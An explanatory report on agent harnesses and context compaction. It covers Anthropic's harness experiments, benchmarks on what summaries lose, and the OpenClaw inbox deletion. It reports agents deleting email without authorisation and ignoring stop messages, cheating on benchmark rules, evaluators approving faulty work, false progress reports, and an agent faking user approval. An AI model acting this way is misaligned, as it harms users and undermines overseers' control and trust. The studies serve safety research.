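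*Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) explains why Anthropic preferred context resets to compaction at the time. After compaction, the same agent continues and may still tend to finish early. A reset starts a new agent with an empty context window and a written handover. In Anthropic's tests, Sonnet 4.5 did not do well on long tasks with compaction alone.

Resets also have disadvantages. Anything missing from the handover is lost unless the next agent can find it in the code. Each new agent uses tokens and time to read the files and check the app before it builds anything. The harness becomes more complicated, because it has to start and coordinate the sessions.

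A separate test suggests that Sonnet 4.5 also made poor use of compaction. On BrowseComp, which measures how well agents find information on the web, its accuracy stayed at 43% however large its compaction budget was. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Anthropic attributes the improvement to better choices about what to remember. The newer models may also be better at searching, and the scores don't separate the two explanations.

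### The planner, generator and evaluator

By March 2026, Rajasekaran had developed a larger harness that also dealt with agents' poor judgement of their own work. When he asked agents to evaluate what they had made, they confidently praised it even when it was plainly mediocre, so he divided the work among three agents.

The planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. The specification describes what the app should do and leaves most technical details open, because a wrong detail would cause errors in everything built on it. The generator then writes the code in stages called sprints, one feature per sprint.

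Before a sprint, the generator proposes what it will build and how to test it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two exchange files until they agree on a "contract" that defines when the work is done. After the sprint, the evaluator tries the running app in a browser and grades its functionality, visual design, code quality and depth as a product. If any grade is below a fixed threshold, the sprint fails and the generator receives a list of faults to repair.

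Rajasekaran's evaluator has an advantage over the critics in the Pokémon harness and in Anthropic's shop, because it can use the app and see what happens. Anthropic also tried showing the evaluator the generator's working record, but preferred a structured handover. According to Prabaker and Wilson, the record can pass the generator's misplaced confidence on to the evaluator.

Separating the roles was not enough. In early runs, the evaluator found real faults, then reasoned that they were minor and approved the work. It also tested superficially. Rajasekaran searched its logs for judgements he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions. After several rounds of this, he found its grading reasonable.

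He compared the harness with a single agent by giving both the same one-sentence request for a program for making retro video games. Both used Opus 4.5.

| Setup | Time | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 20 minutes | $9 | Characters appeared but did not respond to the controls |
| Planner, generator and evaluator | 6 hours | $200 | Playable, with some faults |

The planner had expanded the request into 16 features and ten sprints. The contract for the third sprint alone, on the level editor, had 27 criteria. Among other faults, the evaluator found that the tool for filling a rectangle with tiles placed them only where the user began and ended the drag. The finished program still had problems. Rajasekaran's character overlapped with a platform after jumping onto it, and a wall too high to jump over blocked his way.

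A working game is clearly better than a broken one, but each setup ran only once, and the harness's designer also judged the results. The larger harness cost 22 times as much. For the same $200, Rajasekaran could have run the single agent 22 times and kept the best program, or had it keep testing and repairing its first one. Without such a comparison, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the three roles and how much from the extra work.

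Prabaker and Wilson present the harness as an expensive experiment. They think the full design mainly suits new projects, because developers would have to adapt the evaluator to an existing product's technology and conventions. Prabaker said that other teams had adopted parts of the harness, but he named no tool in use at Anthropic that it had built from start to finish.

### Removing the resets and the sprints

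The harness that built the game maker no longer used context resets. Rajasekaran found that Opus 4.5 largely lacked Sonnet 4.5's tendency to finish early, so he let it work through the whole project in one session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* makes the stronger claim that the behaviour "was gone" and the resets had become useless.

Anthropic's employees disagree about when this happened. In their talk, Prabaker attributed context anxiety to Opus 4.5 and said it disappeared with Opus 4.6. In these accounts, no one says how often either model stopped early, so the disagreement is hard to resolve.

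Even if Opus 4.5 was free of context anxiety, it still needed other help. It had failed to build a good copy of claude.ai from a short request, even with compaction. The resets had dealt with stopping early, while the feature list and browser tests dealt with poor planning and careless checking, which a new model could still have.

Rajasekaran next tried to simplify the rest of the harness. He first cut it back drastically, but the results got worse and he couldn't tell which missing parts had mattered. He then removed one part at a time. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 during this work, and with it he could drop the sprints. The evaluator then tested the app only after a long stretch of building. He kept the planner because the generator built apps with fewer features without it.

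He tested the simpler version by requesting a music production program that runs in a browser.

| Work | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 5 minutes | $0.46 |
| Building, three rounds | 3 hours 20 minutes | $113.85 |
| Evaluation, three rounds | 25 minutes | $10.39 |
| Total | 3 hours 50 minutes | $124.70 |

The evaluator accounted for only 8% of the cost and still found important gaps. After the first round of building, users could not drag sound clips along the timeline. After the second, the record button switched on and off but captured no sound. The finished program had a working mixer and an assistant that could put together a short piece of music. The music was poor, but the evaluator could not have noticed because Claude can't hear.

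This run was cheaper than the one for the game maker, but that doesn't show how much money the simpler harness saved, because the app and the model were also different.

### Harness parts as outdated assumptions

Rajasekaran concludes from this work that every part of a harness rests on an assumption about what the model can't do alone. These assumptions can be wrong from the start or become outdated as models improve, much as an agent's memories go stale. Developers can test whether a part is still useful by removing it and comparing the results.

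Anthropic later did this with Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of the agent's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. For example, Anthropic had instructed the model to write almost no comments, which was wrong for some complicated programs. It now instructs the model to match the surrounding code.

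Some of the deleted text repeated instructions given elsewhere. Earlier Claude models sometimes needed this repetition, or were more likely to follow an instruction near the end of the context window. If newer models follow instructions equally well anywhere in the window, designers need fewer anchors of this kind.

Coding tests are a poor guide to whether a rule against rare accidents is still necessary, though. Anthropic originally used especially strong instructions to prevent disasters such as deleted files. If a model without such a rule deleted something important once in 10,000 tasks, a test with a few hundred tasks would probably show no difference, but a company that ran a million tasks would have about 100 accidents.

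Keeping old instructions can also do harm. Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can make its work worse.

### What later models still need

The same guide describes a weaker form of context anxiety. In very long sessions, Fable 5 occasionally suggests starting a new session, offers to hand over its work or cuts the work short, mostly when the harness shows it how many tokens remain. Anthropic advises developers to hide the countdown or, if they must show it, to tell the model that it has plenty of room left. Anthropic had reported this behaviour gone in an earlier model, so an assumption that a model no longer needs some kind of help can also become outdated.

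Fable 5 also sometimes ends its turn after announcing an action but before taking it. To prevent false progress reports, Anthropic recommends telling the model to check each claim against the result of an action it took in the same session. In Anthropic's tests, this instruction nearly eliminated invented reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. A separate agent with a fresh context still tends to check work better than the agent that did it.

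Anthropic says Fable 5 performs particularly well when it can record lessons in external memory and consult them later. The company suggests storing one lesson per file, with a one-line summary at the top, and deleting notes that turn out to be wrong.

Prabaker and Wilson recommend keeping a general description of the project and a timestamped log. The log records what the agent tried, which bugs the evaluator found and whether the repairs worked, so that later sessions don't repeat failed approaches. They also regularly put the original specification back into the generator's and evaluator's sessions as an anchor. Although Opus 4.6 worked well in one continuous session, they warn, as Du does, that compaction summaries can drift.

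Developers outside Anthropic still divide up long jobs too. An independent developer writing on slhck.info (2026) says coding agents now work for far longer than he would have expected a year earlier, but he doesn't give a whole project to one session because context is still the limiting factor. In August 2026, the programmer Simon Willison asked Fable to build a game, add to a notes file as it worked, and include the notes in every commit. These are individual habits, and neither developer measured whether they improved the results.

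Developers can avoid relying on assumptions about future models by keeping the full record and leaving open how the harness will use it. Managed Agents, the service that Anthropic describes in *Scaling Managed Agents*, saves every event in a log outside the context window. The harness can shorten what the model sees and later fetch any part of the original, such as the events just before a mistake. Anthropic gives the same reason for this as Ji did for keeping dropped text recoverable in Manus. If a new model can handle more text, developers can change what the harness loads without changing how it stores the record.

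How much harness a model needs also depends on the task. Anthropic announced that Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed using only screenshots, whereas earlier Claude models had struggled even with extra tools. The blogger qingze, who repeated the run, accepts the result but doubts that better vision is the main reason for it. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that people can solve, Strands Agents reports that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness, compared with 30.16% without one. Strands Agents develops that harness and compared its own run with a published score, so the size of the gap needs independent confirmation.

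## Controlled tests of what compaction loses

Anthropic's accounts of its coding harness show that compaction works better with some models than with others, but they don't measure how much an agent loses when a summary replaces its history. Two research groups measured this loss in 2026, and their results seem to conflict. In one study, agents failed more than two in five tasks after a single compaction. In the other, GPT-5.4 did about as well with 15 compactions per run as with two.

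### How compaction works

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, used OpenCode, an open-source coding agent that compacts its history in four steps:

1. After each turn, the harness compares the number of tokens in use with a threshold. Most harnesses set it at 90–95% of the context window.
2. When the history reaches the threshold, the harness asks the model for a summary. OpenCode's prompt asks for finished and current work, the files involved, the next steps, important technical decisions, and any requests or constraints from the user that should persist.
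3. The model writes the summary.
4. The harness discards the history and gives the model a fresh context with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue.

After the restart, the user's original request reaches the model only through the summary. Some harnesses also keep the latest turns or the current files word for word.

A harness can also free room without calling a model, by clearing old tool results. Salle and colleagues tested a version that keeps the latest 40,000 tokens of results and replaces older ones with a short placeholder. The name and arguments of each call stay, so the agent can see which files it opened and can open them again. Observation masking works the same way but replaces every result that is more than a fixed number of turns old.

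Another variant saves the full history to a file before the model summarises it, and the summary gives the file's location. Nothing is permanently lost, but the agent has to recognise when it needs to look something up, which was also MemGPT's main weakness.

### CompAct-Bench

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could finish a task after one compaction. Its 200 tasks are 79 web searches for obscure facts, 96 software bugs and 25 office jobs. The agent had already solved every task in three out of three attempts, so a later failure was unlikely to come from the task's difficulty.

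For each task, the researchers took one successful run and cut it after about 25%, 50% or 75% of its actions. One of twelve models then shortened the history to about 10% of its length in characters. The harness prompted the model for up to 30 revisions to reach that length, so that no model could gain an advantage by writing more. The agent then continued from the summary, with its files as they were at the cut and the original task instructions word for word. Regardless of which model had written the summary, the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 for searches and coding, and on GPT-5.5 Codex for office jobs.

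The agent could also take only as many actions as the original run took after the cut. In one coding task, the original run took 30 actions and the cut came after the 22nd, so the agent had eight.

On average, the agent finished 56.7% of the tasks. It did best with summaries by Claude Opus 5 (68.5%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (65.5%), and worst with those by Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro (46.0%). The uncertainty range for Opus 5 runs from 62.0% to 74.5%, so its lead over Gemini may be due to chance. Across all twelve models, the agent finished about 74% of the coding tasks, 43% of the searches and 32% of the office jobs.

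The scores may be less precise than they look. Chen and colleagues say they had the agent continue from each summary three times and averaged the results. But for every model except DeepSeek V4 Pro, the scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks, which would be unlikely if the three attempts ever had different outcomes.

The drop from 100% to 56.7% probably also overstates the harm done by compaction. An agent's runs vary in length, so even with its full history, it would sometimes need more actions than the original run. The researchers don't report how often it would have finished under the same limit with its full history. The limit was clearly strict, since the agent solved only 48.5% of coding tasks when it had to start them over with about three quarters of the original number of actions.

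### Where the agent's progress is stored

Success on search tasks fell from 52.9% with early cuts to 34.6% with late ones, while success on coding tasks rose from 64.0% to 86.1%. The histories grew longer in both cases, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. Chen and colleagues attribute it to where the agent's progress is stored. A coding agent changes files, and those changes survive the cut. A search agent's progress is the list of names it has found, has ruled out or still has to check, which exists only in its context.

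To test this, the researchers also ran the agent without any summary. The table shows how often it succeeded.

| What the agent had | Early cut | Middle cut | Late cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original files, no summary | 48.5% | 35.5% | 15.6% |
| Coding, files as they were at the cut, no summary | 66.7% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Coding, files as they were at the cut, with summary | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |
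| Search, no summary | 26.9% | 15.4% | 7.4% |
| Search, with summary | 52.9% | 42.6% | 34.6% |

At the late cut, the files alone raised success on coding tasks from 15.6% to 71.9%, and the summary added another 14 points. This supports Anthropic's decision to have its coding agents hand over work through files. At the early cut, the summary didn't help, but the histories there averaged only 2,300 tokens, so a summary had room for only about 230.

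The agent had changed at least one file before 30% of the early cuts and 88% of the late ones. It succeeded in 86.9% of the tasks where it had changed a file and 53.0% of the others. Part of this gap may reflect how close the agent was to finishing, since 41% of the successful attempts after a late cut needed no more than two actions.

An agent can lose knowledge it hasn't yet put into a file as easily in coding as in a search. In a task about SymPy, the algebra library, the agent had found the function it needed to fix a bug but had not edited anything. Four of the twelve summaries left out the function's name, and the agent failed with all four. After one of them, it needed five of its eight actions to find and reread the function. The agent succeeded with four of the eight summaries that included the name.

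For searches, a summary raised success by 26 to 27 points at every cut. Success without a summary fell with later cuts by about as much as success with one, probably because a late cut leaves little time to start over. But a late history contains more progress, so a summary that preserved it equally well should have added more. Chen and colleagues doubt that the action limit alone explains the decline, because within each group of searches the agent was not significantly more successful when it had more actions left.

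### Repeated work and false certainty

More than nine in ten failed attempts ended because the agent ran out of actions. In many of them, it was trying to recover something the summary had left out. Among failed attempts, the agent repeated finished work 18.2 percentage points more often when the summary had omitted an important fact. This is a correlation, and a language model assigned the labels, some of which the researchers checked.

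In one search, the agent had to find the name of a yacht that a seabird had attacked off New Zealand in 2014. Many of the results were spam pages that gave the name as *Peregrine*, and the agent had rightly distrusted them. The correct name, *Seeker 1*, also appeared in a spam result. Spam is a sensible thing to cut first when shortening a history like this, and nine of the twelve summaries left the correct name out. The other three treated it as part of the spam. The agent never searched for it and used its three remaining actions on general searches.

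Less often, the agent stopped early with a wrong answer. The summary had presented a guess as a fact in 56.7% of these cases, compared with 46.0% of the cases where the agent ran out of actions. In one task, the agent had to name a girls' school that merged with a boys' school in the 1990s to form a school with a Latin name. Shortly before the cut, it found Emmanuel College in Australia, which came from such a merger but has a Hebrew name. In the original run, the agent kept looking and found the right school in South Africa.

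Some of the summaries presented Emmanuel College as the answer. After two of them, the agent submitted the wrong girls' school within two actions. The summaries also treated the school's location in a gold-rush town as part of the question, which doesn't mention gold. The agent had added the phrase to its own searches, and it came to look like a fact, as the tea did in Gemini's Pokémon notes.

A summary can also mislead even when it preserves every relevant fact. In another task, the agent was looking for an article with seven authors and had rejected one with eight. All twelve summaries mentioned that this article had eight authors. Four recorded this as a mismatch, and the agent succeeded with all four. The other eight summaries left open whether the article might still be the right one, and with those the agent succeeded three times and ran out of actions five times, often after checking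 the rejected article again. This is only one task, but it shows why counting the facts in a summary is a poor test of its quality.

Compaction occasionally helped. In the longest search, the agent had collected about 700,000 characters of mostly useless results in 145 rounds. The article it needed had appeared in round 22, but the agent hadn't opened it. GPT-5.6 Sol identified the article while writing its summary, and the agent then finished in three actions, compared with 49 in the original run. Ten of the other eleven summaries didn't mention the article but still led to the answer, in 9 to 30 actions. With a much shorter record, the agent no longer went through the same wrong candidates.

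### Long tasks with files on disk

Salle and colleagues studied longer coding tasks from three benchmarks. In PaperBench, an agent writes code to reproduce a machine-learning paper. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds a program that it can run but whose code it can't read. In PostTrainBench, it has ten hours to train a small language model. The researchers varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, which considerably changed the average number of compactions per run.

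| Model | Context window in tokens | Compactions, threshold 160,000 | Compactions, threshold 380,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 4.9 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.05 million | 15.1 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 400,000 | 27.7 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 million | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The threshold made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro compacted too rarely to show an effect. GPT-5.3-Codex, the oldest of the four models, did worse with frequent compaction. On PaperBench, it scored 0.38 with the lowest threshold and about 0.60 with thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more.

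At the lowest threshold, the researchers also tested four other methods, and none did better than plain summaries. Clearing old tool results made little difference on PaperBench. Saving the full history to disk didn't help the two models with larger windows, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. Removing the model's earlier reasoning before the summary lowered GPT-5.4's score from 0.59 to 0.43 but didn't hurt Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.3-Codex.

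Having the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summaries saves money, and it worked about as well for Claude Opus 4.6. But GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, and GPT-5.3-Codex's fell from 0.38 to 0.18. Opus and Haiku both come from Anthropic, which might explain the difference. A developer who changes the model should test the compaction method again.

These tests could easily have missed a small effect. The researchers used three papers, two programs and six training tasks, and planned two runs for each combination. The scores also exclude runs that failed to produce a valid result. Such failures were common on ProgramBench and PostTrainBench, though no compaction method caused more of them across all models.

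### Rules that summaries drop

An agent can score well even if it has lost some of its instructions. To prevent cheating, ProgramBench says the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write its own version from scratch. These rules apply throughout the task, but the prompt states them only once.

The first summary in a run omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules. The average rose to 1.93 by the tenth summary and 2.65 by the thirtieth, even though the model was told each time to include lasting constraints. The model writes each new summary from the previous one and the work done since, so it cannot restore a rule that has disappeared. Part of the rise may come from the mix of models, since GPT-5.3-Codex compacted most often and dropped the most rules.

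| Model | Rules missing per summary, out of 3 | Summaries missing all 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each summary contained the rules. One researcher checked 110 summaries without seeing Sonnet's verdicts. In most disagreements, Sonnet had counted a rule as present when the researcher had not, so the true losses may be slightly larger than measured.

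Real users' instructions disappear in a similar pattern. In 44 recorded sessions between people and coding agents, the researchers identified 269 instructions that still applied when the harness compacted the history. The summaries omitted 19% of them overall, or 24.5% according to a second judge. They omitted 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone, such as an order not to touch a certain file.

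Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue, such as which feature comes next, and neglects what it can continue without, such as the fact that a file is off limits. The files also record much of what the agent has built but seldom record what it must not do. The next section describes an agent that lost a rule of this kind and deleted a user's email.

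### Whether lost rules lead to cheating

Salle and colleagues write in their main text that cheating began before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain its onset, but their detailed results support this only for Claude Opus 4.6. In ten of the 12 runs where that model cheated, the first violation came before any compaction. The same was true of only one of 11 such runs with GPT-5.4 and none of ten with GPT-5.3-Codex. These two models mostly cheated after a summary that had omitted the rule they broke.

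That doesn't show that the omission caused the cheating, because the two models' summaries omitted most rules at almost every compaction. So the researchers looked only at runs in which the agent had broken no rules before the first compaction. For each rule and each summary, they checked whether the agent broke the rule before the next compaction.

The agent broke a rule missing from the summary in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) and a rule still in it in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%). In the recorded user sessions, agents broke 7 of 24 dropped instructions that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of 137 preserved ones (19%). In both comparisons, the odds of a violation were about twice as high when the rule or instruction had been dropped. With so few violations, chance could explain the difference, and the size of any effect is still unknown.

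### Why the two studies differ

The conflict between the studies is smaller than it first appears, because they tested compaction under very different conditions.

| Condition | *CompAct-Bench* | Salle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| History before compaction | 2,300 to 90,000 tokens, on average per group | 160,000 to 380,000 tokens |
| Length of the summary | About 10% of the history | Up to the model |
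| Task instructions | Kept word for word | Kept only if the summary repeats them |
| Limit on further work | As many actions as the original run still needed | Six or ten hours for the whole run |
| Where progress is stored | In the context for searches, largely in files for other tasks | Largely in files |

The action limit probably matters a great deal. An agent that forgets what is in a file can open it again, which makes little difference to its final score if it has hours left but may cause it to fail if it has only three actions left. Chen and colleagues found that the agent tried to recover lost information in 95% of the failed attempts where recovery was possible. Some of those attempts might have succeeded with a few more actions.

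The fixed length also makes *CompAct-Bench* harder, because a 230-token summary can't hold much, however well the model chooses what to keep. The researchers tested how accurately models could produce summaries of other lengths, but they didn't have the agent continue from them, so it is unclear how much better the agent would have done with 20% of the history. *CompAct-Bench* is easier in one respect, since the agent can't lose its original instructions.

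Both studies support saving work in files. Success in *CompAct-Bench* was highest on coding tasks with a late cut, where the agent had usually saved some of its work. These tasks are also the most similar to those of Salle and colleagues. Neither study covers a research task that lasts for days and keeps its findings only in the context. The results for searches suggest that compaction could do much more harm in such a task.

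### Clearing results and removing finished steps

Observation masking is cheap because it needs no model call. Salle and colleagues cite *The Complexity Trap*, a 2025 study by Lindenbauer and colleagues in which agents fixed as many bugs with masking as with summaries, at a lower cost. The runs were much shorter than those in PaperBench, and both methods kept the task prompt in the context. Anthropic reports that clearing old tool results improved its agents' performance by 29% on an internal search test. Clearing made little difference on PaperBench, so its benefit may depend on how much of the history is tool results that the agent no longer needs.

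Age is a crude criterion, because an old result can matter more than a new one. In *Beyond Compaction*, Semenov and Dorofeev (2026) have the agent label each stretch of its work, as it goes, as exploration, such as reading files, or action, such as editing them. The agent also names the explorations each action relied on. When the context exceeds a limit, an ordinary program removes material in a fixed order.

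Suppose an agent reads a settings file to find out why a program stops too early, then changes a time limit there. The compaction program first removes the record of the edit, because the file already contains the change. Only then may it remove the exploration that led to the edit, starting with the model's reasoning, then long search results, then the text of files. A short description of what the agent learned remains. The compaction program never removes the user's messages, so standing rules in them can't disappear. No model rewrites anything, so a guess can't be restated as a fact.

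Semenov and Dorofeev report that an agent completed 89 tasks in a single session of 80 million tokens, with no measurable loss of accuracy compared with running each task in a separate session. This is evidence that a long session need not harm an agent's work. But if separate sessions did equally well, the tasks didn't depend on one another, so the result provides little evidence about whether the method preserves information that the agent needs much later.

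The method relies on correct labels. If the agent forgets to name an exploration that an action depends on, the program may remove that exploration too soon. Frequent removals can also cause more recomputation, because they interfere with the reuse of earlier work. Semenov and Dorofeev acknowledge that in the worst case their method requires more recomputation than compaction, which leaves the earlier text unchanged until the next summary.

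### Checking the summary against the agent's next steps

After an ordinary compaction, it is hard to tell whether the summary is good enough, because everything the agent does next is based on it. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by letting the agent continue with its full history while a model writes the summary. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has usually taken two to four more steps. Another model call then checks whether the summary contains the facts the agent used in those steps and supports the same plan.

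In one example, the agent had to remove calls to a function from one file but leave them in another. In the summary, this became an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and an agent that continued from the summary broke the code. With the full history, the agent would have left the second file alone and started testing, so the comparison would have revealed the error. If a summary fails the check, Slipstream repairs it and adds the latest steps before the agent switches to it.

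The table shows success rates at the middle of the three thresholds tested for each model and task.

| Model and task | Threshold in tokens | Ordinary compaction | Slipstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, coding | 6,000 | 22.0% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, web search | 48,000 | 52.7% | 57.3% |
| Seed-OSS-36B, coding | 6,000 | 30.6% | 37.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B, web search | 24,000 | 52.0% | 53.3% |

Across all thresholds, success rose by 1.3 to 8.8 points, and tasks took 11.3% to 39.7% less time because the agent didn't have to wait for summaries. Letting the agent continue without checking the summary produced most of the time savings but didn't improve accuracy, so the accuracy gain came from the check.

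The check rejected only 5.4% to 8.5% of the summaries in coding. But the thresholds were low, around a fifth of the average run's length, so a run could be compacted several times. If a task involves five compactions and each summary has an independent 7% chance of rejection, the check will repair at least one summary in about 30% of tasks. This may explain how so few rejections could produce a gain of up to 8.8 points.

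Both models are small, and nobody has shown a similar gain for models like Claude Opus 5. The check also covers only what the agent needs soon. In coding, 88% of the observed errors first affected the agent's behaviour within three steps. An order never to delete a folder may not become relevant for another 200 steps, so a summary that omits it could easily pass the check. Slipstream therefore protects the agent's current work better than its standing rules.

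### Letting the agent choose when to compact

Compacting at a fixed threshold can interrupt an agent at a bad moment, such as after it has found the right function but before it has used it. Salle and colleagues mention a harness called SelfCompact, which lets the model decide when and how to compact (Li, Zhang and colleagues, *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, 2026). Memex also learned to choose when to compact.

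Context-Folding, which Semenov and Dorofeev describe, ties the timing of compaction to the structure of the task. The agent opens a separate context for a demanding subtask and returns to the main one with only a summary of the result. This kept the main history near 8,000 tokens while the agent processed more than 100,000 in total. The method requires training the model, partly with a penalty for letting the main history grow too long.

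The two controlled studies suggest that choosing when to compact would help some agents more than others. Changing the compaction threshold made no measurable difference for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had their work on disk and hours left, so better timing could help them little. An agent with few actions left could gain more by saving its edits before it compacts. An agent running a search has no such natural moment to compact unless it writes its candidates to a file, with its reasons for ruling any out.

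## The deleted inbox: how a standing rule was lost

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, posted screenshots of an AI agent deleting her email while she told it to stop. The agent ran on a Mac mini under OpenClaw, an open-source harness for personal assistants, and she gave it orders by chat from her phone.

According to Tom's Hardware, the agent was already archiving old email from other accounts when she asked it to check this inbox too. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026). This approach had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. On her real inbox, the agent started deleting messages in bulk. It wrote in a comment in one of its commands that it would "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" that wasn't on its keep list.

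At 6:00 pm, Yue asked what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept going until she ran to the computer and killed the processes. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she lost hundreds of emails. The agent later wrote that it had violated her instruction and that it had added a hard rule to its memory to show its plan and get approval before acting.

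### What is known about the cause

Yue says her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction in the process. No one appears to have confirmed this independently. Krebs on Security (2026) and Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, rely on her posts, and Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* presents compaction as her belief. None of them reports that anyone examined the agent's logs.

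Before the incident, Yue had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but she wrote that she might have missed something. A leftover instruction could have encouraged the agent to act even if her rule was still in its context. Ahmed reports that Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, called for end-to-end audits of what went wrong. In this case, an audit could start by checking whether the compaction summary contained the rule.

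The compaction that Yue blames for the lost rule can't have removed her stop messages, because she sent them after the deletions had begun. OpenClaw's code suggests another reason why the agent ignored them. At the time, the harness halted a run only if the entire message, regardless of capitalization, was "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit", "interrupt" or "/stop", as OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows. None of Yue's messages matched, though "stop" by itself should have worked.

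Two days after her posts, OpenClaw (2026) released a version that recognises more phrases, including "stop openclaw". The harness now treats all three of her commands as orders to stop, according to OpenClaw's *FAQ*. By default, it passes other messages to the model at the next step of the run. The screenshots don't show whether the February version did the same. If it did, the model read Yue's messages and carried on. If it held them until the run had finished, the model didn't see them in time.

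### A reconstruction with 460 emails

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether compaction can lead to deletions like these. They filled an inbox with 460 emails (about 157,000 tokens), mostly from a public collection of messages from the energy company Enron. An agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, had to go through the whole inbox and suggest what to delete, but not act until told to. Its delete function worked without an approval step. Whenever the agent paused, a script told it to continue but never authorised a deletion.

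When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, using the same summary prompt as OpenClaw. The researchers ran the compaction 20 times with different random seeds. They continued from each summary five times, using a different phrase each time, such as "Keep going" or "Go on", for a total of 100 sessions. In a second set of 100, they repeated the rule in the first message after compaction.

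| Stage | Sessions with unauthorised deletions |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the rule restated | 13 of 100 |

Only 5 of the 20 summaries still contained the rule, and those 5 covered 25 of the 100 sessions. This is a poor result for a prompt with a separate heading for the user's constraints and preferences. One summary changed the job to deleting promotional email and spam, and the agent deleted ten emails after a scripted instruction to continue. Agents deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary lacked the rule (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 where the summary included it (8%).

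The 100 sessions share 20 starting points, so the results are less certain than they would be with 100 independent sessions. Zero deletions in 20 separate runs is compatible with a true deletion rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. The agent might also have become more likely to delete as it neared the end of the inbox, even without compaction. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to let some runs continue with their full history. The evidence for the effect of restating the rule is stronger, because both sets of sessions used the same summaries and mailboxes.

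But restating the rule did not always work. In one session, the agent wrote a statement that resembled the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete function at the same time, and eventually deleted eight emails.

The reconstruction makes Yue's explanation plausible, though it can't show what happened on her computer.

### How often summaries keep a rule

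Wang and colleagues then built a broader test called CONPACT, with 15 standing rules, such as drafting emails but never sending them, not opening files in a confidential folder, and using metric measurements. They added one rule to the first user message in a history of about 100,000 tokens, compacted the history, and had GPT-5.4 judge whether the result still contained the rule. A person judged 50 of the results without seeing GPT-5.4's verdicts and agreed with it on all of them.

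Across eight methods, an average of 17% of the rules survived. Two of the methods don't use a summary. One keeps only the latest five turns, and the other deletes the tokens that a small model classifies as dispensable. Both lost almost every rule. The other six methods each combine a model with a summary prompt. They kept about 23% of the rules on average, with large differences between them. The table shows four of these six, which use either OpenClaw's prompt or a more general one from Anthropic.

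| Model and prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Anthropic | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, OpenClaw | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

GPT-5.4 mini kept the most rules, although its histories were more than twice as long. Scores on chat may be low partly because the researchers joined about 128 separate conversations into each chat history. The model could have treated the rule as part of a conversation that had ended, even though the rule began with "For the rest of this session". The researchers left out models with million-token windows, such as Claude Opus 4.6, because of the cost.

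The researchers also examined 126 rules people wrote in real reports of software problems. No method kept more than 28.6% of them. Real users' instructions were kept far more often in the coding sessions that Salle and colleagues studied, but the models there chose how long to make their summaries, whereas the compacted text in CONPACT averaged less than a hundredth of the original length.

### Length, position and wording

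Summaries of shorter histories preserve more rules. On the tool-use histories, retention reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as the history grew, while the summaries hardly grew. With gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's prompt, they averaged 533 tokens for a 10,000-token history and 631 for a 100,000-token one.

Compacting earlier might therefore help protect rules, but it also means compacting more often. If a rule has an independent 90% chance of surviving each compaction, it has about a 35% chance of surviving ten, almost the same as the 36% that gpt-oss-120b achieved with a single compaction at 100,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues measured only single compactions, so the trade-off is unknown.

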